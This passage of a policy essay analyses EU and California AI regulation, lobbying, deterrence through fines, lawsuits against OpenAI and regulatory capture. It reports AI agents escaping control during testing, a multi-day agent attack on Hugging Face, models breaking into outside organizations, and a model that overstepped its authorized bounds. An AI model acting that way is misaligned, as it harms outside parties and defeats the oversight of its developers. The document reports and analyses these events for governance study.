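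But the drafters also had a legal reason to move discrimination. The Act limits systemic risks to those that come specifically from very advanced capabilities, and a crude program can discriminate against job applicants too. There is no such obvious justification for the copyright changes. Under those changes, companies promise to make reasonable efforts, and it's very hard to show that a company has broken such a promise. The same problem is familiar from the companies' own safety frameworks.

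In 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025), civil society groups objected to the optional list. They pointed out that a developer which chose not to assess a risk could also argue that it had nothing to tell the companies building products on its model. If a bank built a loan assistant on a general-purpose model that the developer had never tested for discrimination, the bank would have to find any discrimination itself, probably knowing less than the developer about how the model was trained.

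Critics also attacked the consultants who helped the Commission run the process. Wavestone, the lead firm, won a Microsoft partner award during the drafting. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that campaigners complained to the European Ombudsman that this was a conflict of interest. Wavestone's link to Microsoft seems less important than the workshops. The consultants mostly organized meetings and summarized comments, and Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties don't automatically amount to a conflict of interest.

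The Code was due by 2 May 2025, but the Commission published it on 10 July. The final text lists four risks that developers of the most advanced models must always assess: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Discrimination isn't on the list, though developers must consider fundamental rights when they look for further risks.

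The lobbying therefore did less damage to the rules on catastrophic risk than to the others. Companies may not have fought those rules as hard. Someone at a nonprofit who followed the drafting told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry had resisted outside evaluation and risk mitigation, but called this "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright".

### Who signed the Code

About 26 companies initially signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Anthropic and Mistral.

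Meta refused to sign the code. It had called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and had said early on that it wouldn't sign without significant changes. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek hadn't signed by January 2026 either, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported. It has to show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. This fits the nonprofit worker's account, since xAI accepted the chapter on catastrophic risks and turned down the one on copyright.

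The drafters needed developers to sign the Code, which gave the companies some power over them. One civil society representative thought the Code would be "a joke" if developers stayed away, so the officials wanted to give them "enough to get them to sign". American voluntary commitments have the same weakness. But a company that refuses to sign the Code still has to obey the Act, and loses an easier way to prove that it does. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, adds that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Meta refused to sign, so it gave up those advantages and still has to obey the Act.

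The duties applied to new models from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains the gap as time for developers to work with the Commission's AI Office on meeting the rules. The Act had set both dates from the beginning, so developers did not win the delay while the code was being drafted.

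### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says that the common description of the law as a postponement of the whole Act is incomplete.

| Rule | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
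| Commission's power to fine their developers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products, such as medical devices, toys and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent | None | 2 December 2026 |

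Frontier developers got four more months to mark the output of their existing products, but their duties as makers of general-purpose models did not change. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August as planned.

The official reason for the delay is that European standards bodies were late in writing the standards for high-risk systems, and governments were late in setting up national authorities. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) states that both problems made compliance a heavier burden than expected. A company that follows an official standard can normally assume that it complies with the law. Without one, the maker of a hiring tool would know that the tool had to be accurate, but not which tests would satisfy an inspector.

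The missing standards are a good reason to wait, but they don't explain everything in the law. The AI Act required companies to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, while the Omnibus requires them only to take measures to support that understanding. Companies could train their staff without the standards, and the main justification in the recitals is the burden on smaller businesses. The training duty already applied, so the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* isn't quite right to say that the law rolled back nothing already in force.

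The dates don't fully fit the official reason either. The Commission had proposed to start the high-risk duties once the standards were ready, and by December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Parliament and the Council dropped the link to the standards, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes, and made those latest dates the fixed start dates. This gave certainty to companies and to anyone who feared an endless delay. But if the standards are ready in early 2027, the public will still have to wait until December for protection that companies could already provide.

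The delay will have some lasting effects, because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties start falls under them only if its maker later changes the design significantly. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 and doesn't change the design significantly could sell it for years without meeting the new requirements. Companies therefore have a reason to launch such products shortly before the deadline. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply eventually, even if their design doesn't change.

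In July 2025, dozens of European start-ups had called for a pause in enforcement, and a coalition that included the founders of Mistral and Black Forest Labs had made a similar appeal, according to BeBeez. Both companies also signed the Code. The delay matched the aims of Meta and the trade groups CCIA and DigitalEurope, according to a report covered in The Brussels Times' *US tech giants allying with European far-right to strip back EU rules*. The digital industry's yearly spending on EU lobbying rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025, a figure repeated in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Digital Omnibus reflects key lobbying messaging from large tech companies*. This spending shows how much the industry cared about EU rules, but not that lobbying caused the delay, since late standards would have been a problem anyway.

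The Omnibus also added a restriction on AI companies, which suggests it was not written only to please them. The ban on sexual images covers apps that advertise this use, as well as general image generators if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from them and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

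### Pressure from the United States

The Trump administration openly opposed the EU's AI rules. In February 2025 Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that EU regulation could "kill" AI, and the administration threatened tariffs on governments that taxed or fined American technology companies. Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission in April to oppose the Code. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the Mission called the Code too burdensome and asked for a pause in implementing the Act.

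The Commission didn't pause the rules for general-purpose models, but it published the Code ten weeks late. The American letter probably wasn't the main cause, since the third draft had already come out nearly a month late before the letter became public. The AI Office said it had extended the feedback period "as requested by all stakeholders", according to STM's *Lobbying intensifies on EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. Publishers thought the draft was too weak, and Spain wanted a thorough revision, so the Commission faced complaints that the Code was too weak as well as too strict.

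The delay to the high-risk rules is closer to what the US government wanted, but European companies wanted it too, and the Commission had its own reasons to simplify. EPRS's *EU AI Code of Practice* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, traces the Commission's push to cut red tape partly to a report on competitiveness that Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, published in 2024, before Trump returned to office. American pressure may have strengthened a policy that the Commission was already inclined to adopt, but nobody has yet shown that it changed the outcome.

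The Commission has kept regulating American companies despite American threats. In June 2026 it ordered Meta to keep WhatsApp open to rival AI chatbots while it investigated the company, according to AFP's *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026). In August the Commission sent developers its first binding requests for information under the AI Act, and in November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their safety incidents.

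Still, a threat can work without leaving much evidence, such as when officials quietly decide not to open a case. Asking questions is much less likely to start a trade dispute than imposing a large fine. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from November that urged the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. The newsletter also cites a Financial Times report that the EU had renewed its push for a global AI agreement after the American midterm elections weakened Trump. So European leaders seem to adjust their diplomacy to what Washington might accept, and they may adjust enforcement in the same way.

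### Did Europe give way?

Critics say that Europe gave way to industry and the United States. Defenders say that it kept the core of the Act and postponed what nobody could implement yet. The defenders are mostly right about catastrophic risk. The Act includes penalties for foundation models, even though France, Germany and Italy wanted none to apply at first. The duties on catastrophic risk also stayed in force when the American government wanted a pause.

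The critics have a better case on discrimination and copyright. Late standards can't explain the cuts to the Code, because its purpose was to give developers something to follow until standards existed. They also can't explain why Parliament's checks on fundamental rights disappeared in 2023. Someone concerned mainly about biological weapons and someone concerned mainly about biased software could therefore reasonably disagree about whether Europe gave in to pressure.

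The Act also had an advantage over the American bills because it had already passed. Governor Newsom could stop SB 1047 alone, and the bill would also have failed if the legislature had run out of time. To delay the Act's high-risk duties, the Commission had to propose a new law, and Parliament and the Council both had to approve it. The new law entered into force only six days before the first of those duties would have started. If the two bodies had not agreed in time, the duties would have applied automatically. An enacted law is therefore harder to remove than a bill is to block, although Colorado did replace its AI Act. President Biden's executive order lacked this protection because one person could revoke it.

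A Commission proposal to postpone the duties on general-purpose models would be the clearest evidence for the critics' reading, especially if it followed a new tariff threat. Late standards would be a weak justification for the delay, because developers have had a code of practice to follow since July 2025.

The high-risk deadlines will be another test of the technical explanation for the delay. If the standards are ready in 2027 and the duties start that December, the explanation will have held up well. If Parliament and the Council postpone the duties again even though the standards are ready, it will look like a pretext. A second delay caused by late standards would be harder to interpret, and it would then matter who had slowed the standards down.

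Documents could settle some of the argument sooner. The minutes of the developers' workshops, which the other participants never received, might show whether the drafters made assessing the risk of discrimination optional for legal reasons or because companies threatened not to sign. The Commission's internal correspondence on enforcement would be even more useful. If it showed that trade officials had stopped the AI Office from fining an American developer, that would be direct evidence that American pressure had worked.

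## Do rules in force change what developers do?

California has been able to fine frontier developers under SB 53 since January 2026, and the European Commission has been able to fine them under the AI Act since August 2026. These rules have probably changed what developers publish, but it's much harder to find a model that a developer trained differently or released later because of the rules. The restraints that burdened developers most in 2026 came from an export-control order and the companies' reactions to their own security incidents.

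### When a fine is large enough to deter

Let F be the fine for breaking a rule, p the chance that the company ends up paying it, and G the company's gain from the breach. A company that cares only about money will obey if

pF > G.

In August 2026 Reuters reported, citing an unnamed source, that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. At that rate, SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation equals about eight minutes of revenue. The AI Act's maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models, 3 percent of worldwide turnover, would be $1.95 billion, or about eleven days of revenue.

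Suppose this company could release a model a week early by skipping a safety test, and the early release would add 1 percent to that week's revenue of $1.25 billion, so G is $12.5 million. If the fine were the only cost, the company would skip the test under SB 53 even if it were certain to be fined. Under the AI Act, a 1-in-150 chance of the maximum fine would be enough to make it run the test.

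But a company that gets caught loses more than the fine. If it commits N violations and also loses L in other ways, such as departing customers, the condition becomes

p(NF + L) > G.

If a developer has a one-in-four chance of getting caught, the fines and other losses from a case must total more than $50 million to deter it. Fines alone would exceed that only if the developer paid more than 50 maximum fines under SB 53. The other losses would be enough by themselves if the case cost the company a thousandth of a year's revenue, which is $65 million. A court order that delayed the next model by six weeks would cost about $75 million, if each week of delay cost the same $12.5 million. Comparing the maximum fine to eight minutes of revenue therefore understates how much a developer has to fear from a lawsuit.

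The figures overstate the threat in other respects. Both fines are maximums, and SB 53 scales its penalty to the severity of the violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue over a breach of the publication and reporting duties, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), so p depends on one office's staff and priorities. The European Commission calculates its fines from the previous year's turnover, which is much lower than current turnover for a company growing this fast. Stelling and colleagues add that it is "legally unclear" what counts as a violation of a company's own framework, which makes vague promises hard to enforce.

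Small fines are likely to enforce only the duties that cost companies little. Publishing a framework might cost a company $200,000 in staff time, which is less than the $250,000 it would expect to lose from a one-in-four chance of a $1 million fine. Delaying a release costs far more. If companies feared only the fines, we should expect SB 53 to make them publish documents but hardly ever delay a release.

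### The frameworks that developers published

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. It also describes the frameworks as having "weak teeth", because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who decides.

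Some of this would have happened anyway. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state bills and finds that those that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice. But the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI published in May 2026 contains something its voluntary policy apparently lacked. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that, under the framework, the company assigns each new model a risk tier in four categories: cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; loss of control; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

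The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, lists the same four risks for developers to assess. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework doesn't include an assessment of loss of control, according to the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. OpenAI says the new document explains how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". So regulation probably led OpenAI to promise to assess a risk that its own policy had left out, though Europe's rules seem to have had more influence than California's.

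It's less clear that OpenAI has done what it promised. Forlini found no risk tiers in the company's published reports on its next three major releases (the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September). OpenAI had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework instead. The Midas Project accused the company of breaking SB 53 at least three times. OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance.

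OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them, which the attorney general could find out by asking. If a court counted each missing tier as a separate violation, three models and four categories would make twelve violations, with a maximum fine of $12 million. If the Midas Project is right, the lapse is odd, because assigning twelve tiers takes little work and even a small fine should be enough to make a company do it. Either OpenAI reads its framework differently than the Midas Project does, or it thinks California is very unlikely to sue.

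A company might not expect to lose such a case, because SB 53 enforces what the company itself has written, and ambiguous wording gives it a defense. In an earlier dispute, in February, the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its policy required for models with high cyber risk. The safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the policy, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", Fortune (2026) reported. After the July attack on Hugging Face, some experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly put these safeguards in place, according to a later Fortune (2026) article.

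Outsiders would also have trouble checking Anthropic's compliance over time. Its Frontier Compliance Framework went through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, and Zhu found that the first three were no longer on the site hosting it. Readers can see Anthropic's list of changes but can't check it against the earlier versions.

### Incident reports under SB 53

The public has so far learned almost nothing about incidents through SB 53. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the July attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. The law covers a short list of incidents that happen outside tests, such as deaths, injuries and dangerous deception by a model.

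The public learned that OpenAI was responsible because the company said so. OpenAI also let in outside investigators, including METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had dealt with the problem afterward. A state investigator with legal powers wouldn't have had to accept those limits.

The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That's sensible, because officials who receive a report about every minor fault may miss the serious ones. But a threshold that excludes this attack, which lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, is too high.

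Officials may know more than the public does, because they receive confidential incident reports and large developers must send them summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models used internally. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Members of the public can also report incidents, but Cal OES only "may" review their reports, while it must review developers', according to the statutory text reproduced by Counsel Stack.

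From 2027 the attorney general must produce a yearly summary of whistleblowers' reports, alongside the one on incidents, according to ZwillGen. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 eleven days after the hearing. It was the first major developer to call for changes to the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose confidential information, which describes the July attack fairly well. But the request, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, would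 require developers only to monitor. The state would learn much more if they also had to report what they found.

How badly SB 53 has done depends on what it was meant to do. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) looks for proof that companies can control the risks and concludes that the law provides "merely" a disclosure of their intentions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) treats the law as a first step, meant to produce evidence for later rules, but still says California should make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents. That seems right, because a law meant to produce evidence has a serious gap if it misses the best-known incident of its first year.

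California had announced no fine or lawsuit under SB 53 by early December.

### The European Commission's first requests

The Commission has stronger powers than California. Under the AI Act it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine a developer for an incomplete or misleading answer without proving that the model was unsafe. Developers that signed the Code of Practice must send the Commission's AI Office every update to their frameworks, so officials should have the old versions that the public can't get.

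So far the Commission seems to have gone no further than requesting information in August and November. The November open letter was still urging it to evaluate models and impose fines.

After four months, it is too early to call this a failure. Officials need evidence that will survive a challenge in court, and their first requests would look the same whether they were preparing a case or avoiding one. A demand for access to a model, or the Commission accepting a partial answer without objecting, would be better evidence of which they are doing.

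The companies' guess about p matters a great deal because the maximum fine is so large. If the company with $65 billion in revenue thinks it has a 1 percent chance of paying the maximum, its expected fine is $19.5 million, more than the $12.5 million it would gain by releasing its model a week early. If it thinks American trade threats have reduced the chance to one in a thousand, the expected fine falls to $1.95 million and the early release becomes worthwhile. Companies would probably learn more about p from one real fine against an American developer than from any number of requests.

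### How a broken promise becomes a deceptive practice

On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, but the first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites laws much older than SB 53. They are the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unfair and fraudulent business practices, and the law on public nuisances, which are activities that endanger or interfere with the community.

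Consumer-protection laws like the Unfair Competition Law can make a voluntary promise enforceable. Suppose a company tells customers that it tests dangerous models only in sealed environments and watches them constantly. If that isn't true, and the claim is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them, the company may have engaged in a deceptive practice, even if nobody had ordered it to watch its models. The government normally doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

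The complaint alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, while it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified. That might persuade a judge that OpenAI wasn't unusually careless, but it's a weaker answer to the charge of deception, which depends on what OpenAI told people.

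California Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Taking away the profits is a weak deterrent because the penalty would about equal the gain, so the expected penalty would be less than the gain unless the company were certain to lose. The order to change practices could matter more, because a judge might require OpenAI to contain models during tests in ways that SB 53 does not.

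Bonta's investigation has already produced information that SB 53 hadn't made public. He subpoenaed OpenAI in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The complaint says that OpenAI has since admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta accuses the company of refusing to give details and answering mostly with material already public. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office, and no court has ruled on these claims.

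Deception law unintentionally lets a company protect itself by promising less. A developer that openly weakens its framework, as Anthropic did in February, is hard to accuse of misleading anyone about it. SB 53 limits this a little, because a large developer has to publish some framework and can't make misleading statements about following it.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could bring a similar case nationwide, since federal law also forbids unfair or deceptive practices. It opened an inquiry into AI companies in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs* reports that this was before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The FTC confirmed the inquiry on 30 September, the day after the White House Accord. An official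 told ABC News that the agency was looking into unfair or deceptive acts (*FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026).

The FTC's latest known step was to subpoena OpenAI and Anthropic in mid-October for documents about incidents and safeguards, and for some of their marketing materials. The request for marketing materials fits a deception case because those materials contain companies' claims to customers. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, which relies partly on an unnamed source, says the agency also planned to question top executives and send demands to other AI companies. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reported at the start of October that the FTC hadn't said whether it had found any violations.

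The FTC normally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It usually gets an order instead, and can seek penalties if the company breaks that order. For a frontier developer, an order might be more serious than a fine, because being required to keep a safety promise for many years would prevent the quiet rewriting that Zhu documented.

In August a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI about the attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Eight states sued OpenAI in October over harm they say ChatGPT does to children and adults. On 12 November advocacy groups asked a court to stop five companies from developing AI further, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). That is far more than a court is likely to grant, but even a weak lawsuit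 can add to L, because the company has to defend itself and explain the risk to investors. Anthropic has warned of "unknown legal risks" from rogue agents in the prospectus for its share sale, according to an NDTV Profit headline.

### What restrained developers in 2026

The US government imposed the most abrupt restraint of the year. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 widely and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners. Three days later the government cited national security and ordered the company to suspend foreign access to both, according to Faegre Drinker. Both models were then offline until 1 July.

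If the two models would have brought in 5 percent of Anthropic's revenue at the July rate, 19 days offline cost the company about $170 million, or 170 times the maximum fine for a single violation under SB 53. The 5 percent is a guess, and some customers must have switched to Anthropic's other models, which reduced the loss. But the loss was probably still many times any fine a state could have imposed for a single violation.

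The order's legal basis was export controls, which Congress didn't write as safety rules for AI. Officials decided when to use them and when to stop. Anthropic says it had 90 minutes' warning, so it can hardly have designed the models with the order in mind. Developers now know that the government can issue such an order, and they may consult officials earlier before a release, but they still have to guess what would prompt another one.

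The other restraints that held up developers' work followed security incidents. In August, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some internal work on its Astra model until it had stronger security. It described the improvements as "substantial engineering work", Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI also wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and had held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In late September it announced a broader pause, covering training and other work in which its most capable models could use tools. Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026) that the company would resume training only when confident that it had additional safeguards.

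Anthropic's models broke into three outside organizations during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company said it had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI then held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned an October release, but in internal tests the model didn't reliably stay within what it was authorized to do, according to a September Reuters article that cited the Wall Street Journal. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) also attributes the delay to safety concerns.

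| Restraint | Main cause | What the developer gave up | Possible role of law |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI promises to assess loss of control, May | Law | Staff time, and some freedom to ignore the risk | Strong: the Code of Practice names this risk |
| Two Anthropic models offline, 12 June to 1 July | Government order | 19 days of sales | Export controls, not an AI safety law |
| OpenAI's August pauses | Incident | Two weeks of some training, and a later start for its largest run | Fear of lawsuits, and the duty to follow its framework |
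| Anthropic's summer pause | Incident | Several weeks of riskier training and outside cyber tests | Fear of lawsuits |
| OpenAI's September pause | Incident | Training and other work with tools on its most capable models | Fear of lawsuits, with a state investigation open |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, September | Company judgment | A planned October release | The same |

OpenAI shelved the release after finding the fault in its own tests, though no regulator had forbidden the launch. This is the best evidence from 2026 for Zuckerberg's view that developers restrain themselves. But Bonta's investigation was open at the time, and 15 states were demanding answers. If OpenAI had released a model it knew to be unreliable and the model had then attacked someone, Bonta would have had a much stronger case. A careful company might have held the model back because of the fault, the legal risk, or both.

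The same doubt applies to the pauses, though less strongly. An attack on another company is frightening and embarrassing whatever the law, and a developer that can't contain its models has practical reasons to stop training them. I expect most of the August pause would have happened without SB 53. The best reason to give the law some credit is that it requires OpenAI to follow its own framework, but even that reason is weak, since the company apparently didn't publish the risk tiers the framework calls for.

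Restraint that depends on incidents also comes late. In July the harm was limited, and OpenAI could respond afterward. A rule about containing models during tests would be most useful if it were in force before an incident so serious that developers could not learn from it afterward.

### Data that would isolate the effect of law

OpenAI's records from May to early July 2026 would be unusually helpful for judging whether regulation changed its testing. The company had already promised to assess loss of control, and the Hugging Face attack, which gave it an obvious new reason to do so, had not yet happened. If it started new tests for loss of control in those weeks, regulation was probably the cause, whereas a start only after the attack would more likely be a response to the attack. The GPT-5.6 preview came out during that period without a published risk tier, which is weak evidence that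 the promise hadn't yet changed much.

New York's RAISE Act, which sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, will allow another comparison when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Suppose large developers disclose an average of two incidents each in the six months before that date and five in the six months after, while developers too small for the law's main duties go from one to two. The average for large developers would then have risen by two more incidents than the average for small ones, and that difference would be a rough estimate of the law's effect. But with only a handful of companies in each group, one bad month at one company could produce the same numbers.

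California could make its incident figures more useful by stating how many of the reported incidents the developer had already made public. Reports of incidents unknown outside the company would be direct evidence that the law makes companies disclose information they would otherwise withhold. A total alone isn't evidence of this, because companies might be reporting only what they had already announced.

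The lawsuit against OpenAI may produce the best evidence, if the court makes the company hand over its messages about the August pause and the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Those messages should show whether anyone argued that going ahead would break SB 53, mislead customers or provoke the Commission. If nobody mentioned the law, it would be hard to argue that it had much influence on either decision.

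## Informal pressure on the people who oversee AI companies

Legal power seems to help the overseers of an AI company mainly when they can hold out longer than the company can. In 2023, OpenAI's board used its legal right to dismiss the chief executive, but staff and investors made it take him back within five days. State attorneys general later had much more success. Charities and former employees urged Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, to stop OpenAI from escaping the control of its nonprofit parent. Bonta made a deal with the company in 2025, and he and his counterpart in Delaware won part of what these groups wanted. He sued OpenAI in November 2026.

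### How overseers come to favor the companies

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually get the regulation they want, because politicians need "votes and resources" and an industry with a lot at stake will supply both. He tested this on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, and where railroads carried freight over longer distances and so faced less competition from trucks. The limits also depended on road quality, so legislators were not responding only to lobbying.

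Besides money, the prospect of a later job in the industry may influence officials. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American AI Safety Institute, went on to work for Anthropic. Rishi Sunak, who founded the British institute as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025, though he said he would give the pay to charity. Neither move is evidence that a job offer affected an earlier decision. The prospect of a job can also make an official stricter, because a tough regulator looks competent. In a study of lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that those who later left for private law firms had generally been more aggressive enforcers.

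Overseers also depend on companies for information. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that this makes AI regulation especially prone to capture, because policymakers who know how little they understand turn to experts, many of whom work for the dominant companies. For example, developers got special workshops during the drafting of the European code. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner (2010) described a different tactic, in which companies send an agency so much technical material that public-interest groups can't keep up.

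The last source of informal pressure is a shared outlook. James Kwak, writing about the 2008 financial crisis, argued that regulators had adopted bankers' views partly because they admired bankers and moved in the same circles. AI policy seems vulnerable to this too, because people who understand frontier models often trained together and move between companies, institutes and government. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that regulatory capture need not involve corruption. An official may sincerely come to believe that what suits the companies is good policy.

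That makes capture easier to allege than to prove. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss criticize scholars for often inferring capture merely because a rule suited an industry. They want anyone who alleges capture to show what the public interest required, that the industry deliberately pushed for something else, and that policy shifted toward what the industry wanted as a result.

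Suppose an agency drops a safety test after a company complains, and both the complaint and the decision are public. To show that the complaint weakened oversight, a critic would need to know what the test had caught and what officials were saying before the complaint arrived. The test might have been useless, or the agency might already have planned to drop it.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation, from weak capture, which reduces the benefit of regulation without eliminating it. Even if industry pressure removed SB 53's audits, the law would probably still be better than no regulation, so this would be weak capture.

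The best-known study of regulatory capture in AI policy is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande, 2024), which is based on interviews with 17 experts. In 15 of the interviews, experts said companies influence policy through agenda-setting, meaning that they help decide which problems officials discuss. Advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence over academics in ten, the management of information in nine, and officials' deference to the industry's status in seven. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation with the wrong priorities.

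This gives more support to Teri Olle's fear that companies weaken rules than to Vance's suspicion that they want rules to keep rivals out. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, which opposes a central AI regulator, likewise says that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that would shut out competitors. But the 17 experts can only report what they have seen or suspect, so their answers are a good guide to where to look for influence, and much weaker evidence that it changed a particular decision.

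### OpenAI's board, November 2023

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. From 2019 it ran its business through a subsidiary that capped investors' profits, and the nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. The directors' duty was to ensure that advanced AI benefited humanity, not to make money for investors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They gave no examples. They also removed Greg Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company the same day.

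Over the weekend, investors pressed for Altman's return. On Monday Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Brockman, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, also signed. The employees had money at stake, because a planned share sale valued the company at about $86 billion. But many also admired Altman, and nobody had told them what he had done wrong.

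Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would come back. Of the four board members who had voted to remove him, Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley left the board and only Adam D'Angelo stayed. This is very clear evidence of influence, because the employees had said what they wanted and what they would do if they didn't get it, and the board gave way on the main point the next day.

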